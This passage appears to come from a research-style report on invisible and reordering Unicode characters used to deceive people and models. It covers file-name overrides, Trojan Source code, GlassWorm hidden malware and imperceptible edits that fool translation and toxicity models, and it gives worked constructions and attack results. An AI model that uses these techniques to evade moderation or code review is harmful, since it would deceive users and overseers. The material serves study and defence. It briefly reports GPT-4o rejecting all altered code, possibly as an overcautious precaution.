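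Zero-width joiners are much harder to use as a warning because people send so many emoji that contain them. Rspamd started marking invisible characters in 2019, and Stakhov (2022) corrected false alarms from joiners in a change titled *[Fix] Fix emoji joiner FP* (for "false positive"). A Persian newsletter may also contain hundreds of correctly used zero-width non-joiners.

Context can often separate legitimate uses of invisible characters from suspicious ones. A non-joiner is ordinary between two Persian letters but has no legitimate purpose between the n and the d of "funding". A legitimate tag sequence starts with a black flag, spells the code of a real region and ends with the closing tag, so software can check for that form instead of keeping a list of three permitted flags. Hidden messages are even easier to spot because they use more invisible characters. In Graves's tests, the two-word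 instruction "Reply VIOLET" took 12 invisible characters in one scheme and 96 in the other, while the flag of Wales needs only six.

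## Reordering and deletion controls

Bidirectional controls are invisible, like zero-width spaces and tag characters, but they change the order in which text is displayed. An attacker can use them to store letters or digits in the wrong order and still display them in the right order. Deletion controls, such as backspace, hide extra characters.

### Why mixed text needs an ordering procedure

Hebrew and Arabic text runs from right to left, but the digits of a number run from left to right. A Hebrew sentence containing a price therefore runs in two directions, and many sentences also include brand names or technical terms in Latin letters.

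Spaces and punctuation cause most of the trouble, since they have no direction of their own. The Unicode Consortium (2026) gives an example in the *Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm*, the part of the standard that governs display order. Capital letters stand for Hebrew or Arabic ones:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Stored | he said "I NEED WATER!", and expired. |
| Displayed | he said "RETAW DEEN I!", and expired. |

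A Hebrew reader starts at the right-hand end of the quotation and so reads the exclamation mark first. The mark lies on the boundary between the right-to-left and left-to-right text, and the algorithm gives it the direction of the English sentence.

In outline, the renderer follows four steps:

1. It treats each paragraph separately and normally takes the paragraph's direction from the first letter.
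2. It looks up the direction of each character. Letters are strongly left-to-right or right-to-left. Most digits have a weak direction, which the surrounding text can influence. Spaces and most punctuation are neutral and usually follow the text on either side.
3. It gives each character an embedding level, a number that shows how deeply the character is nested in text of changing direction. Even levels run from left to right and odd levels from right to left. In an English paragraph, the English letters have level 0, a Hebrew phrase has level 1, and a number inside that phrase has level 2.
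4. On each line, it finds the highest level and reverses every unbroken run of characters at that level or above. It then does the same one level down, and stops after the lowest odd level.

The Consortium works through a right-to-left passage that begins with an English word:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Stored | car MEANS CAR. |
| Levels | 22211111111111 |
| Reverse level 2 | rac MEANS CAR. |
| Reverse levels 1 and 2 | .RAC SNAEM car |

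The renderer reverses the English word twice, so it remains readable, and reverses the Hebrew words once.

### Embeddings, overrides and isolates

When the automatic result is wrong, a writer can correct it with three kinds of paired controls:

| Kind | Opened by | Closed by | Effect on the text between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | U+202A (LRE), left-to-right; U+202B (RLE), right-to-left | U+202C (PDF) | Sets the direction of the passage, but letters keep their own |
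| Override | U+202D (LRO), left-to-right; U+202E (RLO), right-to-left | U+202C (PDF) | Forces every character into one direction |
| Isolate | U+2066 (LRI), left-to-right; U+2067 (RLI), right-to-left; U+2068 (FSI), direction of the first letter | U+2069 (PDI) | Works like an embedding, but separates the passage from its surroundings |

The end of a paragraph closes any control still open. Three single marks need no closing character, and each behaves like an invisible letter. For example, a right-to-left mark (U+200F) after the exclamation mark in "I NEED WATER!" puts the exclamation mark between two right-to-left characters, so it appears at the correct end.

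The Consortium later added isolates because embeddings disturbed neighbouring text. In one of its examples, an English sentence gives a book's Arabic title and then its price. The price moves to the other side of the title if the writer embeds the title, but stays in place if the writer isolates it.

Overrides are meant for special cases such as part numbers that mix English letters, Hebrew letters and digits. The Unicode Consortium advises avoiding them wherever possible because of the security risks. Only overrides can reverse an English word or a plain number. In Boucher's example, a right-to-left isolate containing a, b and c appears as "cba", but under the standard's rules it would still read "abc". The letters keep their left-to-right direction inside the isolate, so the renderer reverses them twice, which restores their original order.

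### The account number that changes in translation

Boucher and colleagues illustrate the attack with a payment instruction. The screen shows "Send money to account 1234", but the stored digits are 4321, preceded by a right-to-left override.

| Version | Displayed number | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1234 | 31 32 33 34 |
| Reordered | 1234 | E2 80 AE 34 33 32 31 |

The override raises the four digits to level 1, and the renderer reverses them once. The attacker can leave out the closing control because the number ends the paragraph. Without that control, the renderer would also reverse any words that followed.

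A translation model processes the stored characters, and the French output was "Envoyer de l'argent au compte 4321". Someone who acts on the translation therefore pays into a different account from the one shown on screen in the English message.

The translator arguably followed the standard, which tells software to interpret characters in their stored order and ignore these controls except when displaying text. Deleting the override before translation would therefore leave the wrong number, so a defence has to work out the displayed order first.

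This attack works well on numbers because a rearranged number still looks plausible, while most rearranged words are nonsense. However, the attacker needs an account whose number contains the same digits as the one displayed. Criminals have used the same override to disguise file extensions, and Boucher has used related tricks to hide malicious source code.

### Counting the possible orders

A single override reverses everything it contains. Boucher and colleagues generate a wider choice of stored orders by swapping two neighbouring characters in storage and adding controls that swap them back on the screen. Their program can then treat the pair as one item and swap it with its neighbour, nesting one swap inside another.

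Each swap takes ten controls. To store b before a but display "ab", the sequence is:

LRO LRI RLO LRI **b** PDI LRI **a** PDI PDF PDI PDF

The isolates around a and b make each one a separate unit. The right-to-left override places the first unit, b, on the right and the second, a, on the left. The outer controls keep the pair from affecting the rest of the line.

For a string of n characters, Boucher and colleagues state that the method gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ stored orders with the same display. For the three letters of "abc", that should be 2² = 4:

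| Stored order | Swaps | Blocks of the displayed string | Displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | none | a, b, c | abc |
| bac | a with b | ab, c | abc |
| acb | b with c | a, bc | abc |
| cba | b with c, then that pair with a | abc | abc |

The count is right, and the third column shows why it holds for longer strings. Swapping the results of earlier swaps always reverses a whole block, so every stored order comes from cutting the displayed string into blocks and reversing each one. Each of the n − 1 gaps between n characters is either cut or not, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ possibilities. "1234" has 8 stored orders, and a string of 20 different characters has 524,288. Repeated characters reduce the total because some of the orders are then the same.

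Three letters can be arranged in six ways, so the construction misses two, bca and cab. Other combinations of controls can produce them. In another of Boucher's examples, the stored letters abcdef appear on screen as "defabc" because the isolates swap places while the letters inside each one keep their order. The formula therefore counts the orderings this method produces and is not an upper limit on reordering.

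Three letters don't require all ten controls, since a plain override around each reversed block would be enough. The full set becomes useful at four letters, because its isolates keep neighbouring blocks separate. Without them, if "abcd" were stored as badc with one override around ba and another around dc, the renderer would merge the two blocks into one run and display "cdab".

Unicode limits nesting to 125 levels and each swap uses six, so only about twenty swaps can be nested. The limit hardly matters in practice, because Boucher and colleagues used at most five swaps per text in their experiments on language models.

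### When a reordering becomes visible

The renderer reverses text line by line, after it has decided where the lines break. Suppose an attacker stores "hello world" backwards after an override. The text looks normal in a wide window, but in a narrow one the renderer fills the first line with the characters stored first, so "world" appears above "hello". Swapping characters within a word avoids this problem.

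Arabic letters cause another difficulty because they normally connect. The renderer joins them only within a run of text at the same level, and not across the edge of an isolate. A nested swap inside an Arabic word would therefore leave visible gaps. The method suits scripts with separate letters, such as printed Latin and Hebrew.

The result also depends on which controls the software supports. The standard does not require a system to support any particular control, and programs written before isolates existed may not handle the nested construction. On *Perturbation Generator*, a web page that creates altered text, Boucher reports that the method displayed correctly in Chrome, Edge, Safari and desktop programs built with Electron, which uses Chromium's code. These cover a large share of ordinary web use, but the list omits Firefox and most email programs and word processors.

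### Backspace, delete and carriage return

Deletion controls date from teletypes and punched tape. The ASCII standard included carriage return (U+000D) and delete (U+007F) in 1963 and added backspace (U+0008) in 1965.

In their experiments, Boucher and colleagues added an ordinary character followed by a backspace. For example, "paypal" could be stored as p, a, x, backspace, y, p, a, l:

| Displayed word | Bytes in UTF-8 |
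|---|---|
| paypal | 70 61 79 70 61 6C |
| paypal, with x and a backspace | 70 61 78 08 79 70 61 6C |

If a text contains x, a backspace and then y, a terminal prints the x, moves back one place and prints the y over it. A language model receives both the x and the backspace. In one example, surplus letters in the words "our nation" caused a machine translation system to output "la naissance de l'amour" (the birth of love).

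A carriage return can hide a longer passage by sending the terminal back to the start of the line. In an example from Boucher and colleagues, "Hello" followed by a carriage return and "Goodbye World" appears as "Goodbye World". This works only if the later text is long enough to cover the earlier text. If the two phrases were swapped, the terminal would display "Helloye World".

Backspace and delete characters do not reliably erase text, even in a terminal. Backspace usually moves the cursor without erasing anything, so a surplus character at the end of a text stays visible. Terminals generally ignore a delete character stored in the text.

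Boucher and colleagues nevertheless describe deletions as generally platform independent, arguing that software varies little in how it carries them out. But their website, *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, calls deletions platform dependent and gives Python's print() function as a setting where they work. (Python only passes the characters on, and the terminal does the overwriting.) *Perturbation Generator* warns that deletions are "unlikely to render correctly in any modern browser".

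The website's description is more accurate. In a browser, the x in the altered "paypal" normally stays on the screen, perhaps with a box or a gap after it, so it is as visible as a typing error. An abusive comment altered this way might mislead a moderation model, but visitors to the page would see the extra letters. Deletions therefore meet the definition of imperceptible only when the intended reader uses a terminal or something that behaves like one.

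Even then, copying from the screen usually loses the hidden characters, so the attacker has to submit the stored bytes directly, for instance in a file or through a program that sends text to the model. This is easy for someone attacking a service from their own computer.

### How the four kinds compare

| Edit | Depends on the font? | Depends on the renderer? | Survives copying and pasting? |
|---|---|---|---|
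| Homoglyph | Strongly | Little | Usually, like any other letter |
| Invisible character | Slightly | Somewhat: some programs reveal it or break a line there | Usually, but often lost from PDFs |
| Reordering | Hardly at all | Yes: the program must support the controls | Usually, if the selection includes the controls |
| Deletion | No | Strongly: works in terminals but not in browsers | Rarely |

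Reordering has an advantage over homoglyphs because it displays the genuine characters. However, every swap leaves ten unusual control characters in the file, while a homoglyph leaves one ordinary letter. A program can easily find these controls, which are rarely needed in text that is entirely English.

Boucher found that bidirectional controls survive copying and pasting in most modern browsers, editors and operating systems. A partial selection can still spoil the attack. If an override makes "account 4321" display as "account 1234", someone who copies only the digits, without the override, will paste 4321.

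## Disguised file names and source code

An override in a file name or a line of code deceives the person who opens the file or approves the code about what it will do. The computer still acts on the stored characters.

### File names that hide their type

Windows decides how to open a file from its extension, the letters after the last dot. A name ending in .exe belongs to a program and one ending in .pdf to a document. An attacker can make the first look like the second with a right-to-left override (RLO, U+202E):

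| | File name |
|---|---|
| Stored | `report⟨RLO⟩fdp.exe` |
| Displayed | `reportexe.pdf` |

The renderer displays everything after the override in reverse, but the stored name still ends in .exe, so Windows runs the file as a program. If the attacker also gives the program a PDF icon, the stray "exe" in the displayed name is the only visible clue.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Masquerading* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists the trick as technique T1036.002. Its examples include a Windows screensaver (a program with the extension .scr) that appears as "March 25 rcs.docx". Of the five hacking groups it names, BlackTech and Ke3chang disguised email attachments this way, and Bronze Butler and Ferocious Kitten disguised other malware. According to the entry, the fifth, Scarlet Mimic, used the left-to-right override. This may be a slip, because that character would not change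 how an English name looks.

Securelist's *Zero-day vulnerability in Telegram*, a report from the security company Kaspersky, describes the best-documented case, a series of attacks on the messaging service's Windows program that began in March 2017. The sender renamed a JavaScript file so that it appeared as "photo_high_resj.png". When the recipient clicked on it, Windows showed its standard security warning, unless the recipient had switched that off. Choosing "Run" started the malware.

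The attacker then controlled some victims' computers through a Telegram account, which the computers checked for new commands every two seconds. Other computers mined cryptocurrency for the attacker while displaying a decoy picture. Kaspersky also found copies of victims' Telegram folders on the attackers' server. All the cases it detected were in Russia, but it could see only computers that reported to its own software. Telegram fixed the fault after Kaspersky reported it.

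The trick still works in ordinary email. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported that scammers were still using an encoding method, apparently this one, to disguise Windows files as harmless documents. Its example was a fake Microsoft 365 delivery report that asked the recipient to complete a tax form.

How the name appears depends on the program displaying it. In a test by the technical blog Metadata Consulting (2022), the Windows file browser displayed the false extension, while the command prompt displayed a box in place of the override. According to MITRE ATT&CK, the graphical tool for editing the Windows registry, a database of settings, also displays the reversed text, while the command-line tool does not by default. Email programs and archive tools also either apply the override or reveal it, so the name in an attachment list is not reliable evidence of the file's type.

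The technique is much easier to detect than to prevent, which MITRE considers hard because the technique abuses a normal system feature. Elastic's *File with Right-to-Left Override Character (RTLO) Created/Executed*, a rule for security software, raises an alarm when a Windows computer creates a file with U+202E in its path or starts a program with U+202E in its name. False alarms should be rare, because ordinary Hebrew and Arabic names don't need an override. However, the rule would miss a name that an attacker rearranged with isolates instead.

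### Trojan Source

In 2021 Boucher and Ross Anderson, Boucher's doctoral adviser, used the same controls to disguise source code, the text that programmers write. They called the attack Trojan Source. A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run, while an interpreter runs it directly.

The attack targets code review, in which one programmer reads another's changes before accepting them. Open-source projects often take changes from strangers, and companies build products on those projects, so one bad change can reach a lot of software. An attacker can also post the code on a question-and-answer site for others to copy.

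Compilers process characters in stored order and usually reject control characters among the commands. Most languages, however, allow them in comments, which are notes for human readers that the compiler skips, and in strings, which are pieces of text that the program handles as data. The rules for display order don't depend on where a comment or string ends, so a control left open inside one can change the displayed order of the rest of the line, including the code. The attacker must still make the displayed line look like valid code.

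Boucher gives three ways of doing this:

| Attack | Stored line | Displayed line |
|---|---|---|
| Early return (Python) | `''' Subtract funds from bank account then ⟨RLI⟩''' ;return` | `''' Subtract funds from bank account then return; '''` |
| Commented-out check (C) | `/*⟨RLO⟩ } ⟨LRI⟩if (isAdmin)⟨PDI⟩ ⟨LRI⟩ begin admins only */` | `/* begin admins only */ if (isAdmin) {` |
| Stretched string (JavaScript) | `if (accessLevel != "user⟨RLO⟩ ⟨LRI⟩// Check if admin⟨PDI⟩ ⟨LRI⟩") {` | `if (accessLevel != "user") { // Check if admin` |

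The Python line comes from a function that takes money out of a bank account. On the screen, "return" appears as the last word of a comment between two sets of triple quotation marks. In the stored line, the comment ends before that word, so Python runs "return" as a command and leaves the function. The next line, which subtracts the money, never runs, so an account that should drop from 100 to 50 stays at 100.

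In the C example, a reviewer sees a short comment followed by a test of whether the user is an administrator. In the stored file, the test is inside the comment, so the compiler skips it and the program shows everyone the message meant for administrators. The opening brace at the end of the displayed line is stored as a closing brace, which the renderer mirrors.

The JavaScript line appears to compare the user's access level with "user" and end in a comment, but the apparent comment is part of the string. An ordinary user's level doesn't match that string, so the program treats that person as an administrator. An attacker could cause the same mismatch more simply by putting a zero-width space inside the string.

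### Languages and editors that were vulnerable

Boucher wrote working attacks for 12 languages: C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, Assembly and Solidity. Some of the results looked odd. In C, for example, the mark that ends a comment, `*/`, becomes `/*` when the renderer reverses it. Writing `/*/` avoids this, but a careful reviewer might question it. Only Solidity, a language for contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, had any defence beforehand. Its compiler rejected overrides and embeddings but accepted isolates, which were enough for the attack.

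Most tools for reading code gave no protection either. In October 2021 the editors Visual Studio Code and Atom displayed the deceptive version on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. So did the websites GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab in Chrome, Firefox and Edge. A few editors revealed the controls, including IntelliJ on all three systems. Many editors colour comments differently from code, and some attacks produced strange colouring. The cursor may also jump when someone moves through the line with the arrow keys. Boucher doubts that most developers would notice or investigate these signs.

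Homoglyphs can also deceive reviewers. Boucher defined two functions whose names both looked like "sayHello", one with a Latin H and the other with a Cyrillic Н. This worked in 10 of the 12 languages, though the GCC compiler for C and C++ rejected it and the Rust compiler gave a warning. An attacker could use this to replace a password-processing function with a copy that also sends the password to a stranger. Invisible characters in function names were less useful because most compilers reported an error.

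After Boucher and Anderson published the attack, open-source contributors suggested another version that puts a zero-width space between the two characters that end a comment. The comment then stays open, so the compiler skips the code after it.

### The disclosure and the responses

Boucher and Anderson told the makers of affected software before telling the public. They wrote to 13 companies and open-source organisations between 25 July and 4 August 2021, and agreed to publish on 1 November, 99 days after the first message. Several recipients had hired outside firms to sort incoming reports, and those firms quickly closed many of the reports as harmless. Asking for a review by the company's own staff usually solved this.

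In September the researchers brought in CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates such disclosures, which raised the number of organisations told in advance to 19. Five companies paid rewards totalling $11,232. Companies typically pay nothing for reports that come through CERT/CC, so researchers who want a reward have a reason to approach each company separately, even when a fault affects the whole industry.

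Boucher recorded these responses:

| Software | Response |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Warning banner, and a symbol on the affected line |
| Bitbucket | Displays the controls as code points |
| GitLab | Marks the controls and suspicious homoglyphs in red |
| Visual Studio Code | Displays the controls as code points in red; draws a box around suspicious homoglyphs |
| Emacs | Highlights suspicious uses of the controls |
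| Visual Studio, Sublime Text | Ignore the controls when displaying code |
| Rust, GCC | Compiler warning, switched on by default |
| Julia | Rejects controls left open in comments and strings |
| LLVM, the project behind the clang compiler | Warning in a separate checking tool |
| Python | Possible change in a future version |
| Go, C# | No commitment |
| Java, Node.js | No change; "not a bug" |

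Julia was not among the 19 and acted after reading the public announcement.

GitHub checked whether anyone had already used the attack by searching the public changes it received between January and mid-October 2021 for reordering controls left open in comments or strings. Of more than a billion changes, 7,444 matched, and 2,096 of the files involved were still public. The controls were benign in 98.8 percent of the results. Some were in malformed Hebrew or Arabic text, and Boucher suspects that programming tools had inserted most of them.

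The other 1.2 percent used related techniques, though not necessarily to cause harm. One was a security tool's test example, and others were programs that generate disguised file names. Two came from people who had received the confidential warning and were trying out the attack in public. The Rust project searched every package ever submitted to its library and found no sign of the attack. These results suggest that Trojan Source was rare or unused in public code before November 2021, but they don't cover companies' private code.

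### Who should fix it

Either the compiler or the editor can block the attack, so the makers of each could leave it to the other. Oracle, which maintains Java, replied that the fault lay in code written to confuse reviewers, and that its Java team doesn't make review tools. Others argued that compilers should only compile, and that separate programs called linters should check for suspicious code.

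The developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript, objected that an interpreter may not detect the problem until the program is running, so a false alarm could disrupt a working service. They recommended scanning the code before it runs.

Boucher thinks compilers should give a warning because it would reach everyone who uses them, while a linter protects only those who run it. Most C compilers already warn about the notoriously unsafe function `gets`. GitHub's search also supports adding a compiler warning. Nearly all the matches were innocent, but there was only about one for every 130,000 changes, so few programmers would see the warning.

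Rejecting only the reordering controls left open in a comment or string is enough to stop that text from rearranging the surrounding code. A complete ban would penalise people who write comments in Hebrew or Arabic. A compiler warning comes too late for someone who reads a change on a website and approves it before compiling, so Boucher recommends defences at several stages.

The Unicode Consortium announced a working group on the problem in January 2022. Its later standard for source code, Unicode Technical Standard 55, makes code editors responsible for much of the protection. It recommends that they order each word, string and comment separately when displaying code, so that a reordering control inside a comment can't move the code after it. The standard also covers warnings about confusable names, which compilers and linters are better suited to issue.

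### Code hidden in invisible characters

In October 2025, Koi Security reported malware, which it named GlassWorm, that used a different method to hide its code from reviewers. GlassWorm was spreading through Visual Studio Code extensions on Open VSX, an open-source alternative to Microsoft's extension marketplace.

A compiler or interpreter doesn't treat invisible characters as commands, so code hidden in them needs a small visible program to decode and run it. Variation selectors are convenient for hiding code because Unicode has 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte. A reviewer sees what looks like an empty string and a few lines that process it.

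iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions* reports that the attackers compromised seven extensions on 17 October, and that these had more than 10,700 downloads. Veracode's *GlassWorm* later put the total at 35,800 or more compromised installations. Download counts are a poor measure of victims, because one developer may install an extension several times and automated requests can inflate the total.

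According to SecurityWeek's *Supply Chain Attack Targets VS Code Extensions With ‘GlassWorm’ Malware*, GlassWorm stole developers' login details for GitHub and the package library npm. It also targeted 49 cryptocurrency extensions and used victims' computers to relay the attackers' internet traffic. Koi calls it a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. The attackers sent it instructions through a blockchain, which is hard to take down, and used Google Calendar as a backup.

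Security tools can detect the hidden code if they check for invisible characters, although Techzine repeats Koi's statement that the code was invisible to security tools as well as developers. The selector scheme uses four bytes for each hidden letter, so even a short program leaves thousands of bytes that have no ordinary purpose in source code. Koi found the attack because one extension, CodeJoy, was behaving abnormally. Open VSX responded by scanning extensions when developers publish them.

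In November, ThaiCERT's *Warning to VSCode Users* (2025) named three more extensions that used invisible characters, with over 10,000 downloads between them. In March 2026, the security company Aikido found at least 151 GitHub projects that attackers had compromised between 3 and 9 March, according to Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code*. GitHub's 2021 warning covered bidirectional controls but not invisible characters.

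OpenSourceMalware's *GlassWorm Invades GitHub, NPM, VS Code, and Python* attributes more than 430 compromised projects to the same campaign. It combines three companies' reports and describes only one of them as being about invisible characters, so Aikido's count of 151 is the safer minimum for hidden code. In October, *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) linked two more malicious extensions to GlassWorm, colour themes with thousands of installations. By then the name referred to a series of attacks, so an extension linked to GlassWorm doesn't necessarily contain invisible code.

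### Language models as code reviewers

Tom's Hardware reports that the attackers appeared to be using language models to write convincing, harmless-looking changes to accompany the hidden code. Developers also use language models to check code. A model that reads the stored characters could detect a trick that a person can't see, or it could misinterpret the program.

*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (December 2024) tested three older OpenAI models on 300 programming problems with JavaScript solutions. The researchers altered between 20 and 100 percent of each solution and asked the models whether the code matched its description. The correct answer was always "yes", and all three models gave it every time for the unaltered code. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the altered code, averaged over five levels of alteration.

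| Model | Reordering | Invisible characters | Deletions | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 43.7% | 54.6% | 34.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 33.1% | 57.7% | 19.1% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

Homoglyphs did the least damage to the GPT-3.5 models, partly because only some characters have a look-alike, so a 20 percent alteration changed fewer letters than with the other methods.

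GPT-4o answered "no" to almost everything. The researchers conclude that it detected the special characters and rejected the code as a precaution, but they concede that the experiment can't show why it answered "no". Every description in the experiment matched its code, so the results can't show whether the answers came from caution or confusion.

A more basic problem is that most of the altered programs would no longer run. A JavaScript command doesn't work with a Cyrillic letter or a backspace in it, and a program stored backwards is nonsense, so "No" was arguably the right answer about the stored code. Reordered programs several lines long would also have looked wrong to a person, because an override stops at the end of a line. A Trojan Source attack, by contrast, needs code that runs and looks normal.

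The results are therefore weak evidence about real attacks, and the models are long out of date. Current coding assistants can run a short program that lists every unusual character in a file, but the models in Graves's tests rarely acted on hidden text without a hint. A better test would give an assistant working Trojan Source programs mixed with clean ones, without mentioning hidden characters, and count both the attacks it missed and the clean programs it rejected.

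## Attacks on translation, moderation and classification models

Translation services, comment filters and spam filters mostly rely on trained models that take stored characters as input. In 2021 Boucher and colleagues showed that a single method could attack many of these models. They searched for the way of storing a sentence that would most damage the model's output while leaving the sentence looking the same.

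### How each edit changes the input

Homoglyphs and invisible characters replace familiar words with rare or unknown tokens in the model's input. Even an invisible character between two words adds an unfamiliar token. Reorderings also give the model letters in the wrong order, and deletions add extra letters.

Most of these models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to interpret each token in the context of the others. Boucher expects unknown tokens to change how a model treats the words around them, so the damage could spread beyond the altered word, but the experiments measured only the final outputs.

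Splitting a word can be especially harmful when the pieces are words themselves. In one of Boucher's examples, a zero-width space divides "father" into "fat" and "her", and the French translation refers to "ma masse adipeuse" ("my body fat").

### The attack as a search problem

Let x be the original text, f(x) the model's output, and p(x) the text after the attacker's edits. The attacker can pursue three goals:

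| Goal | Condition | What the search tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | f(p(x)) ≠ f(x) | Maximize the distance from the original output |
| Chosen output t | f(p(x)) = t | Minimize the distance from t |
| Slow output | time(f(p(x))) > time(f(x)) | Maximize the running time |

For text, the distance is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into the other. If a classifier's probabilities are available, the search can use those instead.

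The perturbation budget b limits the edits that turn a text x into its perturbed version p(x), so that dist(x, p(x)) ≤ b. Boucher used budgets from zero to five, where each unit allows one invisible character, one homoglyph, one swap of neighbouring characters, or one extra character followed by a backspace that deletes it.

Trying every possibility is impractical. A 50-character sentence has 51 places to insert an invisible character, and five insertions chosen from three such characters can produce about 845 million different strings.

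Boucher therefore used differential evolution, a search method that improves a group of candidates by combining them:

1. The program creates 32 random candidates. Each is a list of numbers that specifies the edits, such as their positions and which characters to insert.
2. It applies each candidate to the text, submits the result to the model and scores the output.
3. For each candidate, it picks three others, a, b and c, and builds a trial version. It goes through the candidate's numbers and, with a fixed probability, replaces each one with a + F × (b − c), where F is a constant between 0 and 2. It always replaces at least one number.
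4. It scores the trial version on the model and keeps it if it does at least as well as the candidate it would replace.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for at most ten rounds and returns the best candidate.

Suppose each candidate inserts one zero-width space, and a, b and c put it at positions 4, 9 and 5. If F is 0.5, the trial position is 4 + 0.5 × (9 − 5) = 6. Early on, the candidates are scattered, so b − c tends to be large and the search makes long jumps. As the candidates converge on a good solution, the jumps become shorter. (The pseudocode in Boucher's thesis subtracts b from itself, which would leave no jump at all. It also maximizes the distance for a chosen output, although the accompanying text correctly says to minimize it.)

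With 32 candidates and ten rounds, the program needs 32 + 10 × 32 = 352 model outputs per text if it saves the scores. On Boucher's machines, the search took about seven minutes per sentence for translation and 18 seconds for toxicity detection. It isn't guaranteed to find the best possible edits, so a longer search could do more damage.

An attacker may not need the search. When Boucher altered texts by hand, the first or second random attempt usually worked, especially against classifiers, which have only a few possible outputs.

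### Results on open models

Boucher tested five openly available models for translation, toxicity detection, textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither), named entity recognition (labelling the names of people, places and organizations) and emotion detection.

| Task and model | Texts | Strongest result with up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
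| English–French translation, Facebook's Fairseq | 500 | Translation quality near zero |
| Toxicity detection, IBM | 250 | Performance down by up to 75% |
| Entailment, Facebook's RoBERTa, any wrong label | 500 | Large drop in accuracy from a single edit |
| Entailment, same model, chosen label | 100 | 80.0% success |
| Named entities, a BERT model, chosen label | 500 | 90.2% success |
| Emotions, a DistilBERT model, chosen label | 500 | 79.2% success |

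The standard measure of translation quality is the BLEU score, which compares the words and short phrases in a translation with those in a human one. A score of 100 means a perfect match. Boucher gives a worked example for the sentence "And I think about my father":

| Invisible characters | BLEU | French output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Correct |
| 1 | 19.3 | Says something about "un bout de course" and "my father" |
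| 2 | 12.4 | Says something about worry and body fat |
| 3 | 1.9 | Warns against confusing one person's soul with another's |
| 4 | 1.9 | Mostly the word "parent", over and over |
| 5 | 0.9 | Mostly the word "Et" ("And"), over and over |

In the version with one edit, the invisible character splits "about" into "a" and "bout". *Bout* is a French word meaning "end" or "bit", so the model may have copied it. The versions with fewer edits are arguably more dangerous, because a French reader who knows no English has no reason to doubt a grammatical sentence about souls, whereas a page of "Et" is obviously a fault.

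The success rates for chosen labels are inflated because they include attempts that needed no edit. In the entailment test, the attacker aimed for each of the three labels in turn, and one of them was normally the label the model already gave. If every attempt at that label succeeded, an 80 percent total means that the edits worked in about 70 percent of the other attempts. The same correction for the six emotions gives about 75 percent.

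The 90.2 percent success rate for named entities is even harder to interpret, because Boucher counted an attack as successful if the model gave the chosen label to at least one token. A sentence that already contains a person's name therefore counts as a success for the label "person" without any edit.

The attack works almost as well without access to the model's probabilities. When Boucher repeated the entailment test using only the final label, the success rate fell from 80.0 to 79.6 percent. This matters because many moderation systems reveal only whether they accepted a message.

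In an attack on toxicity detection, altering the insult "You are a coward and a fool" lowered its estimated probability of being toxic from 96.8 percent to 8.2 percent. The alteration used deletions, which browsers don't hide. Homoglyphs and reorderings also worked on IBM's model and would be much harder to notice.

Boucher also compared the imperceptible edits with five earlier methods that make visible changes, including TextBugger. With a budget of ten, the imperceptible edits fooled the entailment model about as often as the earlier methods, so their advantage is that readers don't see them.

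### Why three models ignored invisible characters

Invisible characters had no effect on the IBM toxicity model, the named-entity model or the emotion model. Boucher suggests that the models were either trained on text containing these characters or used tokenizers that ignore them.

The tokenizer is almost certainly the reason. All three models belong to the BERT family, and BERT's standard tokenizer deletes every character that Unicode classes as "control" or "format" before it splits the text into words. The only invisible characters in these experiments were the zero-width space, non-joiner and joiner. All three are format characters, so the models received the same input as they would have without them.

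This also explains why the other edits still worked. The tokenizer deletes a backspace but leaves the surplus letter in front of it. It deletes bidirectional controls but leaves the letters in their stored order. It keeps a Cyrillic а because that is an ordinary letter.

The entailment model uses RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT whose tokenizer works on bytes and keeps every character. Invisible characters did affect this model. Keeping every character is usually an improvement, but in this case it also preserves the attacker's edits.

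### Slowing a model down

A sponge example is an input that makes a model unusually slow. Boucher searched for edits to 500 sentences that would slow down the Fairseq translation model, and the edits at least doubled its running time. Reorderings had the largest effect, probably because each swap adds ten characters for the model to process. A translation model also produces its output one token at a time, so it needs more computation when an edit makes it repeat "Et" dozens of times than when it produces a short, correct sentence.

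An attacker could overload a service by sending many such texts at once, but sending longer texts also wastes computing time and requires no special characters. Earlier researchers achieved a greater slowdown by putting Chinese characters into Russian text. The advantage of imperceptible edits is that the texts look normal, so ordinary users might copy and submit them without suspicion. Boucher measured the slowdown only on the open model, and a commercial service could limit the damage by capping input or output length.

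### Commercial services in 2021

Boucher repeated the translation attack on Google Translate and Microsoft Azure. Because these services charge for use, the tests covered only 20 sentences and three search rounds per service. The edits lowered translation quality on both services, and texts altered to attack one also worked on the other. An attacker could therefore develop an altered text on one system and use it against another without sending the target hundreds of suspicious queries.

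In a similar test on 50 toxic comments, Boucher found that Google's Perspective API, which websites use to score comments for toxicity, was also vulnerable. The thesis presents the results for all three services as charts without exact figures, and any percentage based on 20 or 50 texts would be approximate.

*Fall of Giants*, by Luca Pajola and Mauro Conti of the University of Padua, reports a larger test of commercial services, limited to inserting zero-width characters. It covered 12 services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft and used 1,094 hateful tweets. The method required no search, since a program found the negative words in each tweet and inserted a zero-width character either in the middle of each word or between every pair of adjacent letters.

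The table gives the median scores for toxicity and negative sentiment, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Service | Plain text | One character per negative word | One between all letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective, toxicity | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator, offensiveness | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Amazon Comprehend, negativity | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
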